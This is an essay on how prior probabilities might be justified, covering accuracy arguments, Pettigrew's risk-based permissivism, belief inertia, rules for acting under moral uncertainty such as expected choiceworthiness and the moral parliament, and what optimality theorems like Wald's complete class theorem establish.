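If we judged priors only by how close they are to the truth, the best prior would give 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, as Schwarz points out in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*. Someone who was certain, without any evidence, that spacetime is non-Euclidean would be right, but we would call her lucky rather than rational. So he suggests that a rational prior must also lead to the truth in other situations that could easily have arisen. To explain "easily", he ends up appealing to what our own priors make probable. He admits that this is a peculiar position and says he would be happy to do better.

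Other philosophers measure accuracy with a scoring rule, which gives a person's credences a penalty that depends on what is true. A popular rule, the Brier score, subtracts each credence from 1 if the proposition is true or from 0 if it is false, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose someone gives 70% to Goldbach's conjecture and 30% to its negation. Her penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the conjecture is true, and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it is false.

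Accuracy gives another argument for coherence. If the penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of squared errors, a person who gives 60% to a conjecture and 60% to its negation has a penalty of 0.52. If she gave 50% to each, it would be 0.50. Both figures are the same whether the conjecture is true or false. Her credences are "accuracy dominated", meaning that some other set of credences does better in every possible case. For any finite collection of propositions, the credences that avoid this are exactly the coherent ones.

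Like the Dutch book argument, the accuracy argument depends heavily on what counts as possible. If we count only cases that are consistent with arithmetic, certainty in the right value of an unchecked digit of pi dominates a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten values. In ethics, the argument also requires that there be a truth for credences to be close to. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that the standard arguments for Probabilism mostly carry over to moral uncertainty, but only if moral claims can be true or false.

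We can't choose among the coherent priors by picking the one with the lowest expected penalty, because the expected penalty depends on the credences used to calculate it. The person at 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 from her own credences and 0.50 from an even split. Someone at 50% expects 0.58 from the 70% person's credences and 0.50 from the even split. The Brier score is designed so that every coherent person expects her own credences to do best.

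### Attitudes to epistemic risk

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) therefore seeks rules for choosing a prior without using any probabilities. Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to make the worst case as good as possible. For a single conjecture, this gives a credence of 50%, since any other credence has a penalty above 0.50 if the less probable answer is true.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. If the best case gets 70% of the weight, a credence of 70% in the conjecture has a weighted penalty of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, the lowest for any credence above 50%. A credence of 30% has the same weighted penalty. The rule therefore allows someone with this attitude to risk to be fairly confident that the conjecture is true or fairly confident that it is false, but not to be undecided.

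Pettigrew extends the rule to longer lists of possibilities by giving a weight to each case from best to worst. Suppose someone thinks that utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics are the only possibilities, and she gives the best case a weight of 50%, the middle case 30% and the worst case 20%. With the Brier score, her credences in the three theories must be those same percentages, in any order she likes. If she gives worse cases more weight than better ones, she must have a credence of 1/3 in each theory.

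The rule therefore supports permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one response rational. In Pettigrew's version, rational priors can vary widely across people, because people may have different attitudes to risk. A single person often has a range of rational priors too, though a narrower one, as with the choice between 70% and 30%. Pettigrew takes the idea from William James, who thought we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that how much weight to give each is up to us.

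There are simpler arguments for permissivism. Two days after the 2020 US presidential election, Pettigrew and his friends had seen much the same data but had different levels of confidence that Joe Biden would win. The evidence pointed in several directions, and there seemed to be no single right way to weigh it. His six-year-old godson knew only the names of the three candidates, and it seemed reasonable for him to favour any of them. But someone who thinks there is one right response to each body of evidence may say that we don't know what the right response was in these cases. The argument from risk gives a definite source for the differences.

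If rationality required maximum caution, only one prior would be rational. But this requirement needs an argument, since avoiding a large error is only one of the things we want from our beliefs. It would also bring back the principle of indifference, which depends on how we list the possibilities. If we apply maximin to the list with four versions of utilitarianism and one deontological theory, utilitarianism gets 4/5 again. Pettigrew once argued that his godson should divide his credence evenly over the finest possibilities he could distinguish, but has since rejected that argument.

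He also calls his own permissivism fragile, because slightly stronger versions of his principles would lead either to a single permitted response or to contradiction. Another difficulty is how to update. Suppose the woman with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% assigns those probabilities to utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and then rules out virtue ethics. Conditionalization gives 62.5% to utilitarianism and 37.5% to deontology. If she instead applies the risk rule again with the Brier score, considering only credences that give zero to virtue ethics but still weighting all three cases, she gets 60% and 40%. In *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, Pettigrew concludes that people should use the risk rule to choose a prior and Conditionalization after that. He relies on a result he proved with Ray Briggs, that if someone's prior and her plan for updating don't fit Conditionalization,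 another prior and plan will together be more accurate in every possible case.

### Kelley and Neth's dilemma

The accuracy argument seems to support subjective Bayesians, because if coherence is enough to avoid accuracy dominance, accuracy gives us no reason to demand anything more. In *Accuracy and Infinity*, Kelley and Neth show that coherence is not enough for some people with infinitely many credences.

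A woman knows that a lottery will pick a whole number at random, with no number more likely than any other. She gives zero credence to "the number is at most N" for every N. Her credences are coherent if countable additivity isn't required. But whatever the number is, infinitely many of these claims are true, and she gets a penalty of 1 for each, so her total penalty is infinite. Someone who is certain for no reason that the number is 7 does better. If the number is 1,000, he is wrong only about the 993 claims from "at most 7" to "at most 999", so his total is 993.

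Countable additivity doesn't solve the problem. In Kelley and Neth's other example, the probability that a quantity is at least N is 1/√(N+1). Every such claim is false when N is greater than the actual quantity, and the penalty for each false claim is 1/(N+1), so the total penalty is also infinite.

Subjective Bayesians therefore have to restrict which propositions people may have credences in, or accept that accuracy-dominated credences can be rational. Kelley and Neth think that the restriction conflicts with the view's permissiveness. Allowing only finitely many credences would also cause problems, since convergence theorems usually need infinitely many. We could give later propositions less and less weight so that the total penalty stays finite, but many accuracy arguments for coherence rely on weighting each credence equally.

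We can get a similar result for Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a woman gives the conjecture a probability of 70%, and for each number N she has a credence in the claim that it fails at or below N, which rises towards 30% as N grows. If the conjecture is true, all these claims are false and her penalty for each approaches 0.09, so the total is infinite. If it is false, all the claims beyond some point are true, but she gives each of them no more than 30%, so the total is again infinite. Someone who is certain of the conjecture has a penalty of zero if he is right and an infinite one if he is wrong, so he does better than she does if the conjecture is true and no worse if it is false. The problem is probably in the way we add up the penalties, since it would be absurd to conclude that she ought to be certain. But until we find a better measure, accuracy can't justify her prior.

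### Using a set of priors

A cautious person might use a set of priors rather than a single one, update each, and accept only the conclusions that hold under all of them. One motivation for using a set, Vallinder explains, is that our beliefs shouldn't be more precise than our evidence calls for.

Suppose the managers of the company with the algorithm decide to use every prior that assigns the conjecture a 1% to 10% probability of being false. If the possible loss were $5 million, the expected gain would be at least $400,000 on every prior in the set, so they should use the algorithm. If the possible loss were $20 million, using the algorithm would have a positive expected value on some of the priors and a negative one on others, so the set wouldn't determine whether they should use it.

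They need another rule to reach a decision. They could choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across the set of priors, which in this case would mean not using the algorithm, just as if they had acted on the 10% prior. They could also permit any option that is best under at least one prior in the set, which would allow either choice. Justifying one of these rules is no easier than justifying a prior.

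Learning is also a problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose someone knows nothing about a hypothesis and so uses every prior strictly between 0 and 1. She then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true. A prior of about 0.5% rises only to 5%, and one of about 9% rises to 50%. Every posterior between 0 and 1 results from some prior in the set, so her posteriors still cover that whole range, and they will after any further evidence of this kind.

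It also affects predictions about the digits of pi. We can adapt Carnap's rule to let a reasoner start from any probability q that a digit is 3, so that after she finds n 3s among s digits, the probability becomes (n + λq)/(s + λ). The number λ again sets how firmly she holds to her starting probability. Suppose her set of priors includes every q between 0 and 1 and every positive λ. After a million digits, a tenth of them 3s, the priors with a large enough λ have barely moved from q, so her set still includes almost any probability that the next digit is 3.

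She can avoid this by limiting λ. If λ is at most 1,000, the range after a million digits is 9.99% to 10.09%. If it can be as large as a billion, the range is still about 0.01% to 99.9%. But she had no evidence about λ when she chose the limit. Vallinder argues that belief inertia is much more general than philosophers had realised, and that it is hard to avoid without giving up the idea that evidence should determine how precise our beliefs are.

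He also suggests that sets of probabilities may suit moral beliefs better than single ones. A set could represent someone who can't decide how much to trust moral intuitions. In the surgeon example, this undecided person could use both the prior of the person who trusts them and that of the sceptic. Both priors give utilitarianism a probability of 50%, so her credence starts there. After one hostile reaction it is between 9% and 50%, and after two it is between 1% and 50%. The range keeps widening as she considers more cases, because her reactions count as evidence under only one of the priors.

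## Credences in moral theories and the choices they produce

Someone who can't settle on a single credence in utilitarianism may still have to vote on a hospital policy that only utilitarians would support. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such decisions, most of which start from credences the person already has. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue briefly that most of us should be less sure of our moral views, but they otherwise leave aside which credences to have.

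### Where moral credences could come from

The case for being less sure of a moral theory rests partly on psychology. In experiments, people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19% of the time. Nobody can score moral beliefs in this way, but someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and abandons it a year later was probably overconfident too. This is a reason to move extreme credences towards the middle, though it doesn't settle how far. A utilitarian might lower her credence in utilitarianism from 99% to 80% and her critic might raise his from 1% to 20%, and they would still be far apart.

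Arguments can also change a moral credence. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli gives the example of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. One reason to think this wrong is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of doing good but not as the means to it. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more likely that we ought to push the man, but not certain, because pushing him may be wrong for some other reason.

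The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose a woman has a credence of 40% in the doctrine and thinks that, if it is false, there is a 50% chance that we ought to push. Her credence that we ought to push is then 30%, and it rises to 50% if she rejects the doctrine. If she had put the chance at 10% instead of 50%, her credence would rise only from 6% to 10%. Theoretical virtues have a similar limitation. Sepielli observes that philosophers tend to give more credence to theories with fewer basic principles, but the number of principles in a theory depends on which terms we treat as basic.

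In 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 32% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% towards consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) and 37% towards virtue ethics. Respondents could choose more than one theory. Only 20% chose deontology alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 25% virtue ethics alone, while the remaining third combined theories or gave some other answer. In the footbridge case, 56% thought we ought not to push and 22% thought we ought to.

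These percentages aren't credences, because the share of people who lean towards a theory can differ from their average credence in it. If every philosopher gave 40% to virtue ethics and 30% to each of the others, all of them might report leaning towards virtue ethics. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey.

A larger problem is whether philosophers' opinions are evidence at all. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), who ran the survey, note in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that the results might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on the truth. They think it is unclear whether it does, so they don't claim that their survey is such a guide. Someone who thinks philosophers mostly absorb their teachers' views could give the results no weight, just as the sceptic in the surgeon example gives no weight to moral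 intuitions.

### Probabilities that express confidence

The simplest account of moral probabilities is that they are people's degrees of confidence. On this account, a woman who gives utilitarianism a 35% chance is just describing her state of mind. The 35% doesn't have to be a physical chance or a frequency, which is an advantage because basic moral claims, if true, seem to be true necessarily and at all times.

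Sepielli finds this account inadequate for two purposes that rules for acting under moral uncertainty are supposed to serve. One is to help us decide whom to blame. A Nazi who was very confident in his moral views doesn't escape blame for acting on them, so it seems to matter how well grounded his confidence was. The other purpose is to guide action. Someone who is certain that a drowning child needs help reasons "the child needs help, so I should jump in", without considering her own beliefs. It would be odd if people who were less than certain had to reason from their beliefs instead.

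He therefore distinguishes reporting a credence from expressing it. "I am 70% confident that she will win" reports a credence, whereas "she will probably win" expresses one and is about the election. He calls the probabilities in statements like the second epistemic. "She will win" can be false even if everybody believes it, and he argues that claims about epistemic probabilities are likewise independent of our opinions.

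But something has to determine which of these claims are correct. Relative to all the facts, every truth has probability 1. To get a probability of 50% for a coin landing heads, we leave out facts about the future, or about movements too small to see. It is harder to know what to leave out for moral claims, which don't concern the future and may be knowable by reflection alone. Sepielli suggests that an account of how we acquire moral knowledge might show that some moral truths are harder to reach than others, but he doesn't develop one.

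This problem has a partial solution in mathematics. When we assign a probability to an unchecked digit of pi, we leave out the results of calculations nobody has done, and we can count the steps they would take. We have no comparable measure of how far a person is from discovering that utilitarianism is true or false. Sepielli's distinction explains how two people can disagree about the probability of utilitarianism instead of merely describing themselves, but it doesn't show that either is right.

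### Realism, constructivism and expressivism

Whether a moral prior could be correct also depends on what moral claims are about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and 62% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards this view. If realism is true, moral credences can be accurate or inaccurate, but this doesn't help someone choose a credence before she knows which theory is true. A realist would also need to explain how our intuitions are connected to the moral facts. A good explanation might settle how much more likely we are to have a given intuition if utilitarianism is false than if it is true.

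Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce, such as agreement among reasonable people or careful reflection on one's own values. In the survey, 21% favoured a view of this kind. On this view, a credence in utilitarianism is a forecast of the procedure's result, and we could collect some evidence about that result, for instance by recording how many utilitarians give up the theory after years of study. We would still have to decide which procedure counts. If it starts from each person's own values, two people could both be right to have different credences in utilitarianism, because they are forecasting different results. A prior could then be correct for one person without being privileged.

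Expressivists, at 11%, hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe facts. On the simplest version of this view, a moral prior has no facts to be right about, although it could still be coherent or fit with a person's other attitudes. Many expressivists try to make room for moral truth, which brings them closer to realists.

Non-cognitivists have to explain what moral uncertainty is, which MacAskill and colleagues consider a significant problem for them. A person can be nearly certain that eating fish is slightly wrong, or think there is a small chance that it is very wrong. These are different states of mind, but if a moral judgment is just disapproval of a certain strength, it is hard to see how they differ.

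### Expected choiceworthiness

The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a moral theory favours it, expressed as a number. MacAskill and colleagues argue that, when a person has definite credences and can compare these numbers across theories, she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = sum, over all theories T, of (credence in T) × (choiceworthiness of A according to T)

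Suppose a man is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He is certain that only pleasure and suffering matter, but unsure whether the pleasure and suffering of fish do. They matter a tenth as much as those of humans on a pro-fish theory, and not at all on a humans-only theory. He would get 10 units of pleasure from the fish curry and 5 from the tofu curry. The fish curry would also cause 1,000 units of suffering to fish, which count as 100 on the pro-fish theory.

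| | Pro-fish theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −90 | 10 |
| Tofu curry | 5 | 5 |

If his credence in the pro-fish theory is 25%, the fish curry has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15, and the tofu has 5. He should choose the tofu, although he thinks the fish curry is probably the better choice. If his credence in the pro-fish theory is p, the fish curry's expected choiceworthiness is 10 − 100p, which is higher than the tofu's only if p is below 5%.

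The main argument for this rule is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a doctor doesn't know which of two equally likely diseases her patient has. One drug would completely cure the first disease but kill a patient with the second, and another drug would do the reverse. A third drug would almost completely cure either disease. She should give the third drug, even though she knows one of the others would work better.

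In the moral version, Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole dose, she will live at a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she will live at 100. If Susan splits it, each will live at 49. Susan is sure that we should add up welfare, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but it has an expected score of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving either patient the whole dose.

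Splitting the dose is best for any credence between about 2% and 96% that Charlotte's welfare counts fully, so Susan's exact credence hardly matters. When a compromise is nearly the best option on every theory, people can therefore agree to it without first agreeing on priors, but the man with the menu has no such compromise.

### Credence and scale

The scores for the two curries are based on the assumption that human pleasure matters equally on both theories. Suppose we divide the pro-fish scores by ten, so that the fish curry gets −9 and the tofu 0.5. A person who was certain of the pro-fish theory would still make the same choices. But for someone with credence p in that theory, the expected score is now 10 − 19p for the fish curry and 5 − 4.5p for the tofu, so the fish curry scores higher until p reaches about 34%.

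More generally, suppose we multiply the pro-fish scores by k. The tofu is then better by 95k on the pro-fish theory, and the fish is better by 5 on the humans-only theory. The man should choose the tofu if

(p / (1 − p)) × k > 1/19

The credence odds and the relative scale affect his choice only through their product. The same holds for any other decision involving these two theories, since changing p and k while keeping the product fixed doesn't change how the options rank.

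Suppose one diner has a 25% credence in the pro-fish theory and uses the original scale, while another has a credence of about 77% and uses the scale divided by ten. Their odds are 1 to 3 and 10 to 3, so both have a product of 1/3 and will make the same choices. If they then hear an argument that both consider ten times likelier to exist if the pro-fish theory is false, both products fall to 1/30 and both diners switch to the fish. They would even bet the same way on which theory is true if each valued the winnings by the standards of the true theory.

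So we can't defend a moral prior just by pointing out that it leads to sensible choices. A 25% credence in the pro-fish theory leads to the tofu and to the right choices about fishing quotas and aquariums, but so does a credence of 77% on the smaller scale, or 1% if we multiply the pro-fish scores by 33. If we trust the choices, they support a certain product of the theory's odds and its scale, but they can't support a credence until we have an independent way to set the scale.

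An expressivist might reply that there is nothing beyond the product, because it measures how strongly a person disapproves of eating fish. Then there would be no question of which moral prior is right. It would also mean that the two diners don't really disagree, even though one thinks the pro-fish theory is probably true and the other thinks it is probably false.

### Comparing scales between theories

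In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden uses two views about population to argue that there is no principled way to set the scale. On the total view, one world is better than another if it contains more happiness. On the average view, it is better if its people are happier on average. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If we use total and average happiness as the scores, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. The policy then has the higher expected score unless a person's credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. If we multiply the scores on the average view by 12 billion, the threshold becomes 50%. Neither view gives a reason to prefer one multiplier over another.

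Ted Lockhart proposed scoring the options in each decision so that the best option on every theory gets the same top score and the worst gets the same bottom score. With two options and two theories that disagree, the person then follows the more probable theory, so the threshold for the curries becomes 50%. Lockhart thought of this as treating the theories fairly, but Sepielli replies that theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly. Hedden objects that the rule rules out, without argument, the possibility that a decision matters much more on one theory than on another.

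When theories aren't comparable, MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out. The result depends on which options we include. If we consider only the two curries, the threshold is again 50%. If we add the option of going hungry, with a score of −40 on both theories, the spread of the humans-only scores increases greatly, so we have to shrink them, and the threshold falls to about 8%. The man would never choose to go hungry, yet adding this option could change which curry he should buy. We could instead include every conceivable option, but we would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

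Sepielli once suggested setting the scale by finding options that both theories rank in the same way. The total and average views rank one-person worlds with happiness levels of 10, 4 and 2 in the same order, so we could give these worlds the same scores on both views. But both views also rank worlds with two equally happy people at those levels in the same order. The total view then gives 20, 8 and 4, while the average view still gives 10, 4 and 2. We can match the scores for one-person worlds or for two-person worlds, but not both.

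He now thinks that the comparison can be part of what a person is uncertain about. Suppose a student learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She thinks that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be less serious than she had thought. She is therefore uncertain between two theories on which cruelty to humans is equally bad.

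This seems right for the curries too. Someone who starts to worry about fish doesn't usually conclude that human pleasure matters less, so the original scale and its 5% threshold are more natural than the alternative. It is much less clear how to compare utilitarianism and deontology, which disagree about why harming people is wrong. Sepielli accepts that many comparisons may be impossible, or too rough to use.

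Suppose the man is also uncertain about the scale, and thinks that the original pro-fish scores and those scores divided by ten are equally likely to be right. The average multiplier is 0.55, which gives a threshold of about 9%. If he instead keeps the pro-fish scores fixed and thinks the humans-only scores are equally likely to need multiplying by 1 or by 10, the average multiplier is 5.5 and the threshold is about 22%. He is uncertain about the same ratio in both cases, but the answer depends on which side of the ratio he holds fixed, as it did when we compared chickens with people.

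Jacob Ross defines the scale by what it would be rational to choose. Roughly, a hundred times as much is at stake on one theory as on another if a person divided between them should follow the first whenever her credence in it is above 1%. Hedden replies that this definition is circular if we want to use credences to find out what to do, because we would already have to know what is rational at each credence. He allows that it could help make our judgments about such cases consistent, but says he has few such judgments to start from.

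Some theories don't fit on an ordinary scale. An absolutist may hold that it is wrong to take any risk of murdering someone, however likely the act is to save a life instead. No finite score for murder produces this result. An infinitely negative score does, but then anyone with positive credence in the theory, however small, would have to avoid every such risk. Her prior would matter only in whether it gave absolutism a probability of zero.

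Hedden also considers theories on which giving to charity is admirable but optional. If giving gets a higher score than keeping the money, someone who is certain of the theory has to give, which contradicts the theory. If the two options get the same score, even a tiny credence in another theory that slightly favours keeping the money means that the person has to keep it.

### Rules that don't compare scales

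We could use a rule that needs no common scale, but it would still need credences. The simplest such rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. The man would then buy the fish curry whenever his credence in the pro-fish theory was below 50%, however much the fish might suffer.

This rule also depends on how we divide credence between versions of a theory. Suppose a woman gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to a theory on which it is wrong to kill one person to save ten. Her favourite theory is utilitarianism, so under this rule she should kill. She then notices that utilitarianism has two versions and gives each 30%. Now her favourite theory is the one that forbids killing, although her credence that she ought to kill is still 60%.

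Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answer that two versions of a theory count as the same theory for someone who is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that most people's credence would then be spread very thinly. For example, someone might be 98% confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, but divide this equally among 98 views about how much more, all of which differ in some rare case she might face. If she gives the other 2% to utilitarianism, it becomes her favourite theory, because each of the other views gets only 1%.

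Susan could solve this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. But she is certain that splitting the dose is not the best option on either theory, so she would have to reject it and risk a serious wrong to avoid a slight one.

Some theories only rank the options, without giving them meaningful scores. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda method from voting theory. On each theory, an option gets a point for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it. We then weight each theory's points by our credence in that theory.

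Suppose a judge believes that a defendant is innocent, but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. Her credence is 35% in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in common-sense morality, which puts a retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in a deontological theory that puts acquittal first and conviction last. An option gets 2 points for ranking first in a theory, 0 for second and −2 for last, weighted by her credence in that theory. A retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so she should order a retrial. Conviction would score highest if her credence in utilitarianism rose above about 60% and the other two fell in proportion.

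Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed an imaginary moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. To stop the largest group from winning every vote, we can have the delegates bargain as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes.

Suppose the pro-fish theory has 25% of the seats. The parliament must choose a curry and decide whether to build a harbour, which would score −10 on the pro-fish theory and 40 on the humans-only theory. Without a deal, the tofu has a 25% chance of winning and the harbour a 75% chance. If the delegates agree to choose the tofu and build the harbour, the pro-fish side gains 0.75 × 95 on the curry and loses 0.25 × 10 on the harbour. The humans-only side loses 0.75 × 5 and gains 0.25 × 40. Both sides prefer the deal, and we never had to compare a point on one theory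 with a point on the other.

But the deal depends on how many seats each side has. If the pro-fish theory had 10% of them, the humans-only delegates would gain only 4 points on the harbour and lose 4.5 on the curry, so they would refuse. They would accept once the pro-fish share passed one ninth, or about 11%. The parliament uses bargaining rules instead of comparing the theories' scales, but it doesn't supply the credences.

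### Should moral uncertainty guide action?

Some philosophers think we should ignore our moral uncertainty and do what is in fact right. On this view, if fish suffering matters as much as the pro-fish theory implies, the man ought to buy the tofu even if his credence in that theory is 1%. If it doesn't matter, he has no moral reason to avoid the fish. Either way, his moral prior would be irrelevant to what he ought to do.

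Hedden accepts that what we ought to do can depend on our uncertainty about ordinary facts. Someone who gives a friend rat poison, reasonably believing it to be painkillers, couldn't have known better and isn't to blame. Hedden doubts that this extends to moral uncertainty, because if basic moral truths are knowable by reflection alone, they are in principle available to everyone.

Anyone can also, in principle, calculate the digits of pi. It still seems reasonable for someone who has to bet on a digit before calculating it to treat its ten possible values as equally likely. Hedden could reply that a bet on pi is a matter of prudence and that morality is different, but the fact that we could discover moral truths by reflection doesn't show that morality is different.

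Brian Weatherson objects that hedging against moral error requires a bad motive. He thinks a good person cares about honesty, fairness and her friends' welfare, not about doing the right thing as such, and he regards that latter concern as a kind of fetish. Hedden makes the narrower claim that wanting to reflect further on a moral question is fine, but wanting to minimise one's expected wrongdoing is not.

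MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both. She should want to keep her promises for their own sake, and also change what she cares about if she discovers that she has been acting wrongly. They add that Weatherson himself allows a person to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair, so someone unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty still needs a way to choose between them. The man with the menu could also be worried about the fish rather than his own moral record.

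They offer two cases in favour of taking moral uncertainty into account. In one, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but it might. She has nothing to lose by choosing the risotto, and it seems clear that she should. This conclusion holds for any positive credence that animal welfare matters, so it doesn't require a particular prior.

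In the other case, Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who will have thought for years about the moral importance of chimpanzees. Paying seems sensible. But if Susan ought to do whatever is in fact best, she ought not to buy the letter, because whichever moral theory is true, it would be better to give the whole dose to the right patient at once and keep the $5. Hedden agrees that people often have moral reasons to reflect further, since reflection tends to lead them to the truth, but it is hard to see how this could apply to someone who already ought to act on the truth.

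Elizabeth Harman's objection uses the example of protesters who shout at women outside abortion clinics. Assuming that abortion is permissible, she thinks the protesters are to blame for the distress they cause, even if they formed their moral beliefs responsibly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone. But they think Susan deserves praise, because she considered all the evidence and arguments she had and chose the option that avoided a serious wrong.

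This reply makes the choice of prior more important. If Susan deserves praise partly because she formed her credences well, we need a standard for forming them well. Following the evidence is not enough, because people with different priors will respond differently to the same evidence. Perhaps being honest and careful is enough, but some of the protesters may have been honest and careful too.

Uncertainty about which decision rule to use also threatens a regress. The man may be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or to follow his favourite theory. If his credence in the pro-fish theory is 25%, he should buy the tofu under the first rule and the fish under the second. He might look for another rule to choose between these two, but he could be uncertain about that one as well.

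Sepielli points out that rules for dealing with ordinary uncertainty face the same problem. He also expects that rules at successively higher levels will often recommend the same action, or at least exclude some of the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person go up only to the first level at which she isn't uncertain, which always exists because nobody can be uncertain at infinitely many levels at once. They acknowledge that someone could doubt this rule too, and that every theory of what to do under uncertainty must contain some rule that applies even to people who don't accept it.

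## What proofs of optimality establish

One way to defend a decision rule is to prove that it is optimal. Mathematicians have done this for many rules, including some that start from a prior. Such a proof does not necessarily justify the prior, because "optimal" has several meanings. A rule can be best given a certain prior without being best in any sense that people with other priors would have to accept.

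### Four meanings of "optimal"

Suppose a programmer is hired to write a program. She can write a fast one that works only if an unproved conjecture is true, a slow one that works either way, or a hybrid of the two. The table shows what she would earn.

| | Conjecture true | Conjecture false |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $100 | $0 |
| Hybrid | $75 | $20 |
| Slow | $40 | $40 |

A program is best in expectation if its average earnings, weighted by her prior, are the highest. If she gives the conjecture a probability of 50%, the fast program has an expected value of $50, the hybrid $47.50 and the slow one $40, so she should write the fast one. The slow program is best if her probability is below about 36%, and the hybrid is best between 36% and 44%.

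The slow program earns $40 whatever happens. This is the best worst-case result, so the maximin rule selects the slow program.

A program is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some case. All three programs are admissible, so this standard doesn't help her choose.

The long-run standard applies to a series of jobs, each with its own conjecture. A rule meets it if her average earnings eventually come close to or exceed those of the best single program. Suppose 40% of the conjectures turn out to be true. The fast and slow programs average $40 a job and the hybrid averages $42, so unless she can tell the true conjectures from the false ones, she has to end up writing the hybrid nearly every time. But the standard doesn't restrict what she writes for today's job. She could write any program she liked for the first thousand jobs and still meet it, because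 a fixed loss makes less and less difference to the average.

Choosing what is best in expectation can also reliably lead to the worse option. Rédei and Jing construct cases of this kind in *Conditionally inaccessible decisions*. In one, a machine produces 1 in 31% of trials, 2 in 34% and 3 in 35%. A woman has to bet a dollar at even odds on either 2 or 3. The better bet is 3, which loses 30 cents on average, while 2 loses 32 cents. But her prior gives 90% to 2 and 5% to each of the other numbers, so 2 looks like the better bet to her.

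Someone then tells her the true frequency of one number, and she divides the remaining probability among the other numbers in proportion to her prior. She expects to gain 31 cents by betting on 2 if she learns the frequency of 1, and 23 cents if she learns the frequency of 3. If she learns the frequency of 2, she expects to lose 32 cents by betting on 2 and 34 cents by betting on 3. She therefore bets on 2 in all three cases. Each bet is optimal given her prior and her evidence, but each is a mistake that costs her a little money.

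### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald, who proposed the maximin rule, also proved, roughly, that every admissible rule is the best one for some prior. Statisticians call this result the complete class theorem because anyone looking for a good rule can consider only the rules that are best for some prior.

We can see why it holds by plotting the three programs on a graph, with earnings if the conjecture is true on the horizontal axis and earnings if it is false on the vertical axis. The programmer can also choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between the fast program and the slow one, so her average earnings can be any point in the triangle whose corners are the three programs. The admissible points are on the triangle's upper-right edge. Through each of them we can draw a straight line with no part of the triangle beyond it, and its slope gives the odds of a prior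 for which that point is best.

Now suppose the hybrid earned only $65 if the conjecture were true. Neither of the other programs beats it in both cases, but a coin toss between them earns $70 on average if the conjecture is true and $20 if it is false, so the hybrid is no longer admissible. It is also no longer best for any prior, because it does as well as the fast program only if the prior is at most 36%, and as well as the slow one only if the prior is at least 44%.

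*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves a simple version of the theorem for a finite number of cases. This version requires all losses to be finite and the set of achievable results to include its own boundary in the relevant direction. For infinitely many cases, *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires the range of cases to be compact, which for numbers on a line means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Each rule's average loss must also vary continuously from case to case.

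Without compactness, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains, the rules that are optimal for a prior generally don't form a complete class. Suppose we want to estimate a quantity that could be any real number from one measurement with normally distributed error. If the penalty is the squared error, reporting the measurement is admissible. But no prior that adds up to 1 makes it optimal, because every such prior favours some region of the line and pulls at least some estimates towards it. As we spread the prior more widely, the pull gets weaker, so reporting the measurement is the limit of a sequence of optimal rules. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the exact match between admissibility and optimality for a prior by allowing priors that give infinitely small weights to some cases.

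The converse also needs a condition. If there are finitely many cases and a prior gives each a positive probability, any rule that is optimal for that prior and has a finite expected loss is admissible. But a programmer who is certain that the conjecture is false would be indifferent between the slow program and a careless version that earns $40 if the conjecture is false and only $30 if it is true. The careless version is optimal for her prior but inadmissible.

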